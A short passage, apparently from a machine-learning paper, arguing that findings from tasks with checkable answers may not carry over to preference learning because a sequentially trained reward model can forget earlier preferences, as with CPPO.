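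Results from tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to preferences, because a reward model trained on a sequence of preferences can forget earlier ones, as CPPO's did, whereas a program that checks arithmetic stays the same. RL could then train the policy away from an earlier preference, even if on-policy sampling would have preserved it under an accurate reward.
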